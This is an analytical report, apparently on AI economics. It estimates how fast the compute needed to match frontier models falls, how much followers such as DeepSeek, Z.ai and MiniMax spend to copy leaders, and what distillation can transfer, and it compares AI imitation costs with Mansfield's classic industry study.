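| Estimate | Method | Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Statistical model, pre-training only | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Llama families | 6 | 1 to 50 |
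| Ho and colleagues | Regression | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues | Cheapest models at each level | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI | Cheapest models at each level | 16 or 60 | 2 to 30,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgment from all the evidence | 10 | 2 to 50 |

Some of the ranges are confidence intervals, but those for the cheapest models show how much the result varied across capability levels.

Published work still uses different estimates from this table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study, and *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives 3 to 60. The choice affects more than lag estimates. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI research could come to accelerate itself. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty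 about the answer, more than all his other inputs combined.

With Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50, a follower that uses a tenth of the leader's training compute would reach the same capability 7 months to more than three years later. The low end of Epoch AI's range is hard to believe for current followers, given the observed lags.

### Why the estimates differ

The 60-fold figure depends heavily on a few models. At one threshold, a score of 45, the compute required appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year. Excluding that threshold lowers MIRI's weighted average from almost 60 to about 25.

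Missing data can cause this kind of result. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely disclose their training compute, so their models are often absent from the comparison. The first model at a given level with a usable compute estimate may then be one like Grok 3. xAI is widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks like a huge improvement. But inefficient models don't fully explain the result, because leaving out both Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B lowers the average only to 44 and leaves the median at 16.

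A newer model may also need less training compute because it uses more compute to answer. MIRI compares two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did better than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies a g of about 40. But it used so many more tokens per answer that it cost more to run, so some of the compute saved in training was used in answering instead.

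Tuning to public tests would also raise g, since it inflates the scores of newer models trained with less compute. Distillation would raise it too, because the follower's total excludes the compute used to train the stronger model.

If developers with more compute also have better methods, statistical models can't easily separate the effects of the two. The 2024 estimate assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption is false and that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times lower, a criticism that Epoch AI calls potentially "devastating".

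Epoch AI's best guess, a rate of 10, seems a reasonable central value for catch-up today. The old rate of 3 leaves out post-training, and early reasoning models alone gained the equivalent of about ten times more compute on some maths and science tests. To serve as the central value, a rate of 60 would have to hold across many levels of capability, but most of the slopes in MIRI's own analysis are well below it.

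### Catching up and moving the frontier

Estimates of g also differ because some measure how quickly the computing power needed to reach an existing capability falls, while others measure how far better methods raise the best achievable capability. Only the first kind belongs in the lag formula.

Catching up is probably faster than advancing the frontier, because a follower knows that the capability is possible and can often learn how the leader achieved it or train on the leader's outputs.

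In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released from 2022 to 2025. They used a regression to split the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into the effects of compute, release period, developer and individual model. Compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. The best model of the last period had used almost 5,000 times as much compute as the best model of the first.

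Methods mattered much more further down the scale. The training compute needed to reach a score of 15% (adjusted for guessing) fell 50-fold among major developers, and 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included smaller ones. But the whole field shared only a 7.5-fold improvement between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. The rest came from particular developers and models.

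A fast catch-up rate is weak evidence that a follower will overtake the leader. If both sides' methods improve at the same rate and their compute grows at the same rate, the gap in effective compute on any given date stays the same, and so does the lag. To close the gap, the follower has to gain compute faster than the leader or find better methods that the leader doesn't also adopt.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

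The lag formula assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with older and newer methods. The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use.

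The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Most of the other changes gave small savings that didn't depend on scale. Together, the gains came to less than a hundredfold at small scale, even after adding published estimates for improvements that the researchers couldn't test.

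Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the scale of models in 2023 and got a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The earlier Epoch AI study had found a 22,000-fold gain over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the 3,360-fold gain came from two changes, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

This makes the old value of 3 a poor guide to what followers can do now. Part of the measured progress came from leaders using more compute, which let them get more out of the Transformer, a method invented in 2017. The measurement also depends on which older design is used for comparison. A series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same efficient design improves in efficiency by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers. Today's followers already use Transformers,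 so they can't gain by switching from LSTMs.

Future gains of this kind would favour the leaders. If a new method reduces the compute a developer needs by a factor of 10 at 10²⁶ FLOP but only 3 at 10²⁵, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute falls further behind in effective compute when both adopt the method. A lag calculated from the leaders' rate of progress would then be too short.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the experiments were small. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²², ten thousand times more. They also did not test post-training, and they used other studies' figures for the effect of better data.

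Two more comparisons find slow progress at small scale. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, examined a public contest to train a model the size of the small version of GPT-2 as fast as possible. The compute needed has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 a year since GPT-2 came out in 2019, or 2.2 when better training data is included. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* looks at nanochat, a project that matched the largest GPT-2 for $73 of training, about 1/600 of the original cost. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 6, and the remaining factor of 100, spread over seven years, comes to 1.9 a year.

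Neither result rules out a rate of 10 for current models, because GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards and both comparisons leave out the post-training methods behind much of the recent progress.

### Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5

It's tempting to estimate g from a single pair of models. Kimi K2.5 came out 173 days after GPT-5, with an ECI score of 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and K2.5's took 5.8 × 10²⁴, a ratio of 11.4. If we treat the two models as equally capable, then

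g = c^(1/t) = 11.4^(365/173) ≈ 170.

That is far above any central estimate in the table. The formula for the lag uses the logarithm of g, which dampens errors, but working backwards from a lag to g magnifies them. Here, any error in the compute ratio is raised to the power of 2.1. Small changes to the assumptions have large effects:

| Change to the calculation | Implied g |
|---|---|
| None | 170 |
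| GPT-5 used a third of the estimated compute | 17 |
| GPT-5 used three times the estimated compute | 1,700 |
| Adjust for K2.5's lower score | 66 |
| OpenAI held its model six weeks longer before release | 62 |
| Adjust for both the score and the six weeks | 29 |
| Match K2.5 with Grok 4 instead of GPT-5 | 3,100 |

The compute estimate is the weakest input. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 "speculative", so it could well be off by a factor of three. The figure for K2.5 has the more confident label "likely".

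K2.5 also scored 1.8 points below GPT-5. By the conversion from the Llama families, closing that gap would take about 1.6 times as much compute. Moonshot would therefore have needed roughly 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach GPT-5's score, which reduces the ratio from 11.4 to 7.3 and g from 170 to 66.

The six-week adjustment assumes that OpenAI finished GPT-5 well before its release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Outsiders don't know whether it did, or how long Moonshot held K2.5 before releasing it.

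Grok 4, with a score of 147.4, is just as plausible a match for K2.5, but that comparison mostly measures how inefficiently xAI used its estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Pairs of models released close together can give even stranger results. GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Ho and colleagues point out that treating this as a trend would imply a 5¹²-fold improvement per year, or more than 200 million-fold.

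The problem remains even when the models' scores match more closely. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2, almost the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released 93 days earlier. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates Claude's training compute at between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the implied g ranges from about 50 to about 300,000.

Epoch AI inferred the training compute of some closed models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from benchmark scores. Using such a model in a matched pair would be circular, because its scores would determine both the match and the compute estimate.

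Even with perfect data, comparing one pair of models couldn't separate progress over time from differences between individual models. Mertens and colleagues compared models from the same developer, after adjusting for compute and release period, and found that those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. Two models released on the same day could therefore easily differ by the factor of 11 that separates K2.5 from GPT-5.

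Comparing models from one developer at nearly constant compute avoids some of these problems. DeepSeek used about 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the May 2025 version of R1 and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for V3.2, which it released 187 days later. The score rose from 142.2 to 146.5, or about 8 points a year after a small adjustment for the extra compute. That converts to a g of about 7, or between 5 and 17 using the range from the Llama families.

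This is much closer to Epoch AI's best guess of 10, and it doesn't depend on a leader's secret training compute. But it comes from only one pair, and the 90% intervals of the two scores overlap. A usable estimate of g would require many such comparisons, spread over at least a year and several developers.

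## Working out what it costs to copy a frontier model

The compute estimates for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 cover only each model's final training run. The full cost also includes experiments, failed runs, staff, data and hardware. A follower can avoid part of that cost by learning from the leaders.

Some of these costs overlap, so they're easy to count twice. A company that rents chips pays for the hardware through its compute bill. The cost of generating training data with a model also appears as compute, while the cost of human labelling appears as staff pay or outside services. According to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, MiniMax outsources its data labelling and has no training clusters of its own, so its accounts contain almost no hardware purchases for training.

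### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known cost figure for a follower's model covers only the final training run. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model it built R1 on, took just under 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. It assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives $5.6 million. That much computing takes about 57 days on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used.

DeepSeek said that its $5.6 million figure left out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, as heise online's *DeepSeek* points out. But when R1 alarmed investors in January 2025, many people took that figure to be the price of catching up with OpenAI.

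The $5.6 million for DeepSeek's final training run is about 0.1% of the estimated $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, but this compares one run with an entire research budget. A fair comparison would use either both companies' final runs or both companies' research budgets.

SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. Critics of the $5.6 million figure often cite this estimate, but it isn't the cost of V3 either. DeepSeek shares the servers with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, and the two companies also use them for trading and for answering customers' requests. SemiAnalysis put the fleet at around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. V3's final run would have used about 3% of the H800s' annual capacity.

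We can get a more realistic estimate from the share of R&D compute that usually goes to final runs, which is between about 10% and 23% at the three companies with usable data. If DeepSeek's share was similar, V3 cost roughly $25 million to $58 million in R&D compute, plus staff.

### What the followers' accounts show

Two followers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spend on R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of that spending went to the final training runs of released models and compares the result with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

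| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Other R&D compute for each dollar of final runs | $9.40 | $3.40 | $7.10 |

The companies disclosed only the totals. To estimate the cost of each final run, Denain and Wu used the formula

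cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour,

where utilization is the share of the chip's peak speed that the training run achieves.

Training Z.ai's GLM-4.7 took an estimated 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H800 chip can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 25% utilization, the run takes 4.9 million chip-hours, which cost $11 million at $2.25 an hour. Denain and Wu use ranges of 15% to 35% for pre-training utilization and $1.50 to $3 for the hourly price, so the cost could be between $5 million and $25 million. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, uses chips less efficiently and would raise the cost.

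The shares in the table are uncertain, even though they are reported with decimals. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending went to one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, its share falls to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's. That figure is a lower bound because the total still includes video research.

The totals have problems too. A separate Epoch AI breakdown puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for January to September 2025. Denain and Wu's figure is slightly lower even though it also covers the previous quarter, so at least one of the two must be wrong. The breakdown also shows that Z.ai spent $183 million in the first half of 2025, which leaves only about $33 million for the previous six months. When spending grows that fast, the share depends heavily on which months an analyst matches to which models.

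None of these problems is large enough to reverse the main result, which is that all three companies spent most of their R&D compute on something other than final training runs.

Compute was also the largest expense at both followers:

| Expense | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $142 million | $183 million |
| Compute for serving users | $38 million | $9 million |
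| Staff | $48 million | $72 million |
| Other | $86 million | $48 million |
| Total | $314 million | $312 million |

Z.ai's spending has grown since then. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) gives an R&D expense of 3.18 billion yuan for 2025, up 45% from 2024. Z.ai's unaudited *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives another 2.13 billion yuan ($317 million) for the first half of 2026. The announcement doesn't separate compute from other R&D costs, but even if all 981 employees worked in research, their pay of 482 million yuan would be less than a quarter of the R&D expense.

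A company's R&D expense also pays for more than one model. Z.ai released six versions of GLM in about 11 months, and could reuse experiments, data and software from earlier versions in each new one. GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and size as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai made it by adding a month of post-training work. Z.ai's entire R&D expense averaged about $53 million a month in the first half of 2026, so GLM-5.3 was fairly cheap for a company that already had GLM-5.2, but a newcomer would also have to pay for much of the earlier work.

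### The imitation cost ratio

The imitation cost ratio is what an imitator spends to produce an equivalent product, divided by what the innovator spent. The narrow definition counts only spending on final training runs, while the full definition counts all of each side's spending on research and development.

We can estimate the narrow ratio from the training compute of two matched pairs of models. DeepSeek-R1 took about 10% as much compute as o1. Kimi K2.5 took about 9% as much as GPT-5, or 14% after adjusting for its lower score. If the speculative estimate for GPT-5 is off by up to a factor of three in either direction, the adjusted ratio could be anywhere from 5% to 41%.

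The full ratio needs a follower with published accounts and a leader's model of about the same capability. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, is a good candidate because CAISI found that it performed like GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In the twelve months to June 2026, Z.ai spent about $540 million on R&D, counting 7.2 yuan to the dollar for the second half of 2025. OpenAI's R&D compute in the twelve months to December 2025 came to about $9 billion, according to a projection cited by Epoch AI. The ratio is

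$540 million ÷ $9 billion = 6%.

This estimate has errors in both directions. Z.ai's total includes staff costs, but OpenAI's doesn't. Adding 50% to OpenAI's total for staff and other costs would lower the ratio to 4%. But OpenAI's research spending also covers products like video generators and unreleased models. If only half of it helped to produce GPT-5.2, the ratio would rise to 12%. Both companies also benefited from research they had paid for in earlier years.

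| Definition | Follower and leader | Ratio | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | DeepSeek-R1 and o1 | 10% | 3 to 30% |
| Narrow, adjusted for score | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 | 14% | 5 to 41% |
| Full | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 6% | 4 to 12% |

The narrow ranges allow for a threefold error in the leader's compute, and the full range reflects the two assumptions about OpenAI's spending. None of these ranges is a confidence interval.

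The two definitions give fairly similar ratios because experiments take up most of the R&D compute on both sides. If we count only compute, and both sides pay the same price for it,

full ratio = narrow ratio × (leader's final-run share ÷ follower's final-run share).

If the narrow ratio is 10% and the final-run shares are 9.6% for OpenAI and 12.3% for Z.ai, the full ratio is about 8%. With MiniMax's share of 22.6%, it is about 4%. A follower that can skip many of the leader's experiments should have a high final-run share and therefore a full ratio well below its narrow one. MiniMax may fit this description, but Z.ai doesn't. The video models could explain the difference between them.

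A follower can match a frontier model for roughly a tenth of what the leader spends, but that is expensive for almost everyone. Z.ai spent 6% as much as OpenAI, which was still more than half a billion dollars in a year.

A follower that copies a model for 10% of the original cost is probably less than ten times as efficient as today's leaders, because the copy comes out months later. Kimi K2.5 followed GPT-5 by almost six months, and by then OpenAI could presumably also have trained another GPT-5 for less. To catch up with the current frontier, a follower needs savings that the leaders can't also make. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, looks for such savings in better methods, the leaders' ideas and the outputs of their models.

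### Inventing better methods

Followers have invented some important methods. DeepSeek developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a simpler form of reinforcement learning. A shortage of chips gives researchers a strong reason to look for savings like these. It also makes unproven methods less risky to try, since a failed run costs a follower much less than it costs a leader.

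Still, leaders seem better placed to find new methods, because they can run more experiments and test whether an idea that works in a small model also works in a large one. Some methods, such as the Transformer, also save more compute at larger scale.

Leaders can also pay more for talent. According to Ho, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while those at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living.

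The record so far also favours companies with a lot of compute. Google and OpenAI developed the modern Transformer-based language model, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and reasoning models. Reasoning models, which a leader invented, are one of the few recent inventions that might have made up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A follower could still make the next such discovery, but there is little reason to expect followers as a group to invent faster than leaders.

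### Reusing the leaders' ideas

Economists call knowledge a spillover when rivals get it without paying its full cost. AI developers learn from each other's papers, from rumours, and by hiring each other's researchers. They also learn from seeing that something works. After OpenAI released o1, other companies knew that training a model to reason at length worked, and several had their own reasoning models within months.

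Ho heard that Anthropic reproduced the method behind o1 within about two weeks of its announcement. If this hearsay is true, another leader copied the method faster than any follower is known to have.

A case from biology shows how much a small team can reconstruct from limited information. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, academics who knew its general design but not the details built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, in about seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Ho estimates that it used roughly half as much training compute.

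Spillovers also save followers less than they might seem to. A follower that knew every detail of a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leaders would keep improving while it did. Followers that know a method only through rumours also have to find out which parts of it matter, which is probably one reason why Z.ai still spends about seven times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs.

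Leaders can copy too, and open-weight followers make this easy by publishing their models and methods. Z.ai reported in its interim results that it had moved from GRPO, which DeepSeek invented, to its own method. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can read the same papers. Researchers also move between leaders and followers in both directions.

Spillovers help followers more than leaders in one respect, because leaders usually have more unpublished knowledge that can leak. A follower several months behind can learn from everything the leaders discovered in those months, but has made few discoveries that the leaders haven't already made. This advantage shrinks as the follower catches up, so spillovers are better at keeping a lag short than at closing it.

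### What distillation can transfer

Distillation is the only one of these savings that clearly favours followers, because it needs a stronger model to learn from. In the original method, a smaller model (the student) learns from the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next word. A customer of a closed model usually receives only the finished text, but a student can learn from that too, and "distillation" now covers both methods.

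Early attempts to copy frontier models were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of output, mostly from ChatGPT. Human raters liked the models' answers because they had ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style. But on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well, the models were hardly better than before this training. The researchers concluded that a follower would gain more from building a better base model than from imitation.

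DeepSeek's experiments with R1 in January 2025 made distillation look much more powerful. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had generated. Ho estimates that the examples contained about 4 billion tokens, about 27 times as many as the largest dataset in the 2023 study.

The three tests in the table below are AIME (hard competition maths), MATH (easier competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

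| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, whereas the Qwen models use all of theirs. The 32-billion-parameter student therefore takes much less storage than R1 but needs almost as much computation per token.

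The extra training was very cheap. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through the data with the 32-billion-parameter model takes

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

At the same prices as in the GLM-4.7 example, this costs about $2,000. Several passes would cost several times as much, and generating the examples costs extra. This sum excludes by far the largest costs, which Alibaba had already paid to pre-train the Qwen models and DeepSeek had already paid to build R1.

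A note in Ho's analysis describes this experiment as distillation from full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes ordinary training on generated examples. The difference matters when estimating what a rival can do, because a company without access to a closed model's probabilities could still train on generated examples if it could obtain similar text.

These results qualify the 2023 finding more than they overturn it. The student models learned both to reason and to imitate a style, probably because R1's answers included the intermediate steps and because the Qwen models already knew a lot of maths. Maths is also a specific task, and Gudibande and colleagues had found that imitation worked well on such tasks when the examples concentrated on them.

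### Why broad ability is harder to copy

The students' results depend heavily on the test. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 95% as high as R1 on MATH but only 69% as high on GPQA Diamond. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. Measured by points above that level, the 7-billion-parameter model kept only about half of R1's advantage over guessing, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept less than a fifth.

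Maths problems of a given kind need a limited set of techniques, which a student model can learn from many worked examples and apply to new problems. But knowledge of chemistry doesn't help much with biology, so the student needs examples from every subject. It also needs enough parameters to store what it learns. This is probably why OpenAI's small "mini" models, which Ho treats as distilled versions of larger ones, often do worse on tests of factual recall.

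Long tasks are also harder to copy, because a teacher's answers mostly show successful work, while a student makes its own mistakes and has to recover from them. If a task has 50 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it, a teacher that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes 78% of such tasks, while a student at 98% finishes only 36%. To close that gap, the student needs practice in which it can fail and try again. Nathan Lambert, a researcher whom Ho cites, argues that this is why strong reasoning across many settings usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning. A follower therefore still has to build the practice tasks and pay for the compute.

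There is little evidence on how much compute distillation saves across many abilities. Ho reports that Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, and therefore about a sixth of the training compute. But Olmo 3's training included other improvements besides distillation, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper bound on distillation's contribution.

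He also points to GPT-5-mini, which probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5. Human voters preferred GPT-5 in only about 56% of comparisons between the two. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two models can get similar votes on everyday questions and still differ greatly on hard ones.

Ho guesses that distillation can save a follower several times as much compute as it uses, though not ten times, if the follower wants broad ability. For a narrow skill such as competition maths, the saving in pre-training compute can be a hundredfold or more. A short lag on one test may therefore be weak evidence of how much compute a follower would need to match a leader's model overall.

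### Anthropic's allegations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese followers of distilling its Claude models on a large scale and in breach of its terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the number of exchanges (a request and its answer) for each company and the skills that it says they were after:

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Compared with the 800,000 examples from R1 | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
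|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 0.2 times | reasoning, grading other answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 4 times | tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 16 times | agentic coding, tool use |

Anthropic doesn't object to distillation in general, and notes that leading developers routinely distill their own models. It says it traced each campaign to the company behind it with high confidence. It says it noticed MiniMax's activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that time, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

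The statement doesn't include the records behind these claims, so outsiders can't check the counts or see how the companies used the answers. Anthropic competes with all three companies and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, which the statement also defends. Anthropic may well have good evidence that the exchanges took place, since it can see the requests its service receives, but it can see much less of what happened to the answers afterwards.

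Independent evidence of copying is weak. Some analysts compare the words that models overuse, and their results suggest that DeepSeek first learned from OpenAI's models and later from Google's. Ho puts little weight on this, partly because he has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's. Denain and Wu mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. But Anthropic doesn't accuse Z.ai in its statement, and the model could have picked this up from AI-written text on the web.

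How much the alleged exchanges could achieve depends on how long they were. Lambert suggests about 10,000 tokens each. At that length, MiniMax would have collected about 130 billion tokens, Moonshot 34 billion and DeepSeek 1.5 billion. If the average were only 1,000 tokens, these totals would be a tenth as large, but MiniMax would still have had three times as much text as DeepSeek used to distill R1.

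Lambert thinks a dataset as large as MiniMax's could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. That seems right, especially for coding and tool use, where the requests were concentrated. But such a dataset could not replace pre-training. Z.ai used about 30 trillion tokens to pre-train GLM-5.3-Flash, more than 200 times as many as MiniMax would have got from Claude.

Buying that much text would also be cheap for a company of MiniMax's size. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, 130 billion tokens would cost about $3.3 million, or 2% of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025.

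DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges with Claude are too few to explain much of its progress. They amount to less than a fifth of the examples in DeepSeek's own R1 dataset, though some may have been more valuable than ordinary answers, because Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade work for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic goes further and says the followers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The exchange counts don't establish this. If the amount of distillation largely determined success, MiniMax should have been the strongest of the three. Yet the best open-weight models on the ECI in early 2026 came from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Other differences between the companies could hide the effect of distillation, and the companies may have learned from other leaders' models too. A proper test would compare two versions of the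 same model, one trained with Claude's answers and one without.

### Whether the savings close a tenfold gap

Ho concludes that followers probably can't make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. We can check this against the open-weight score gap of early 2026, which was equivalent to a factor of about 7 in effective compute (range 5 to 16). If the leaders had ten times as much physical compute, the followers' net advantage in efficiency was

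10 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.4.

The range is from 0.6 to 2, where 0.6 would mean that the followers were less efficient than the leaders. Inventions, spillovers and distillation together would then have closed only a small part of the gap.

Comparing research budgets gives an answer more favourable to followers. OpenAI's projected R&D compute for 2025 was about 20 times Z.ai's whole R&D expense for that year. Dividing 20 by 7 gives an efficiency advantage of about 3, with a range from 1.3 to 4. Both calculations support Ho's conclusion. They also fit his view that distillation narrows the gap severalfold, if the leaders' advantages in talent and experiments partly offset that saving.

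Converting ECI points to effective compute is the weakest step. Leaders' physical compute in 2026 is also largely secret. If the true gap in training compute was thirtyfold, the followers must have recovered a factor of about 4.

Spending has since grown much faster at Anthropic than at Z.ai. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, Z.ai's R&D expense rose from about $220 million to $317 million. Anthropic's costs were about 11 times Z.ai's R&D expense in the first half of 2025 and 28 times in the first half of 2026.

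These totals aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic's includes the cost of serving customers and Z.ai's includes staff. But comparing R&D alone gives a similar result for 2026. R&D World puts Anthropic's R&D expense for the first half of the year at $9.7 billion, 31 times Z.ai's. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $180 million on compute, while Anthropic spent $4.4 billion, according to Sacra.

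Spending figures overstate how fast the gap in computing power is growing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in a single quarter. Part of the increase came from renting compute at short notice, which costs Anthropic significantly more than its long-term contracts, and part from charges for matching employees' donations. Much of the additional compute goes to serving customers, since Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its compute costs over the year.

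But if the whole change from 11 to 28 times carried over to training compute, and followers' savings stayed the same, the score gap would widen by about 4 points, at 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute. At the frontier's current pace, that would add a little over three months to the lag. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which trail by an estimated five to seven months on the ECI, show no sign of such an increase yet, but a model trained in early 2026 would reflect only part of the new spending.

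Using AI to do research could become another saving that favours the leaders. A company with more compute and a stronger model can run more AI agents on its own research, and Ho expects this to matter more over the next few years. Followers have begun to do the same. Z.ai reports that an agent running on GLM-5.3 helped its engineers build the software that serves its newest model and halved the time they needed to develop low-level chip code. But the leaders can use better models for this work, without waiting for anyone else to release them.

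## Comparing with the cost of imitation in other industries

An AI follower can match a frontier model for roughly a tenth of what the leader spent on it. In most other industries, imitators spend more than half of what the innovator did. Some of that difference is real, but some comes from how each study counts costs and how long the follower waits.

### The cost of copying 48 products

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), by Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, is the classic study of imitation costs and the first to measure them, though economists had long argued about them. It covers 48 new products from companies in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. The researchers picked the companies more or less at random from the major ones in the northeastern United States, then picked recent products the same way, as Mansfield explains in *Microeconomics of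 Technological Innovation*. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating company estimated what imitation would require.

In this study, imitation cost means everything a rival spends to develop and launch its own version of a product, including applied research, product specification, prototypes or a pilot plant, investment in plant and equipment, and the start-up of manufacturing and marketing. If the original product was patented, imitation cost also includes the cost of inventing around the patent. Imitation time runs from the start of the imitator's applied research to the launch of its product. The study covered only legal imitation.

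On average, imitators spent about 65% as much as the innovator (the imitation cost ratio) and took about 70% as long (the imitation time ratio).

Few products were close to these averages. The cost ratio was below 0.40 or above 0.90 for about half of the products, and the time ratio was below 0.40 or above 1.00 for about half. Products that cost more to copy also tended to take longer to copy.

For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, even though the copies were no better than the originals. In many of these cases, the innovator had a technical edge from long experience with related products, and its rivals couldn't get that experience from a patent or by examining the product.

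Mansfield's later summaries give the same averages. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, also explains much of the spread by the share of the innovator's costs that went to research, whether the product was a drug that needed regulatory approval, and whether it was a new use for a material that another company had patented.

The research share matters for the comparison with AI because an imitator can often avoid repeating research but still has to build a factory. Suppose an innovator spends $40 million on research and development and $60 million on plant and start-up. An imitator learns enough from the product to do its own R&D for $8 million, but must spend the same on plant and start-up. It spends $68 million in total, so its cost ratio is 0.68. On R&D alone, the ratio is 0.20.

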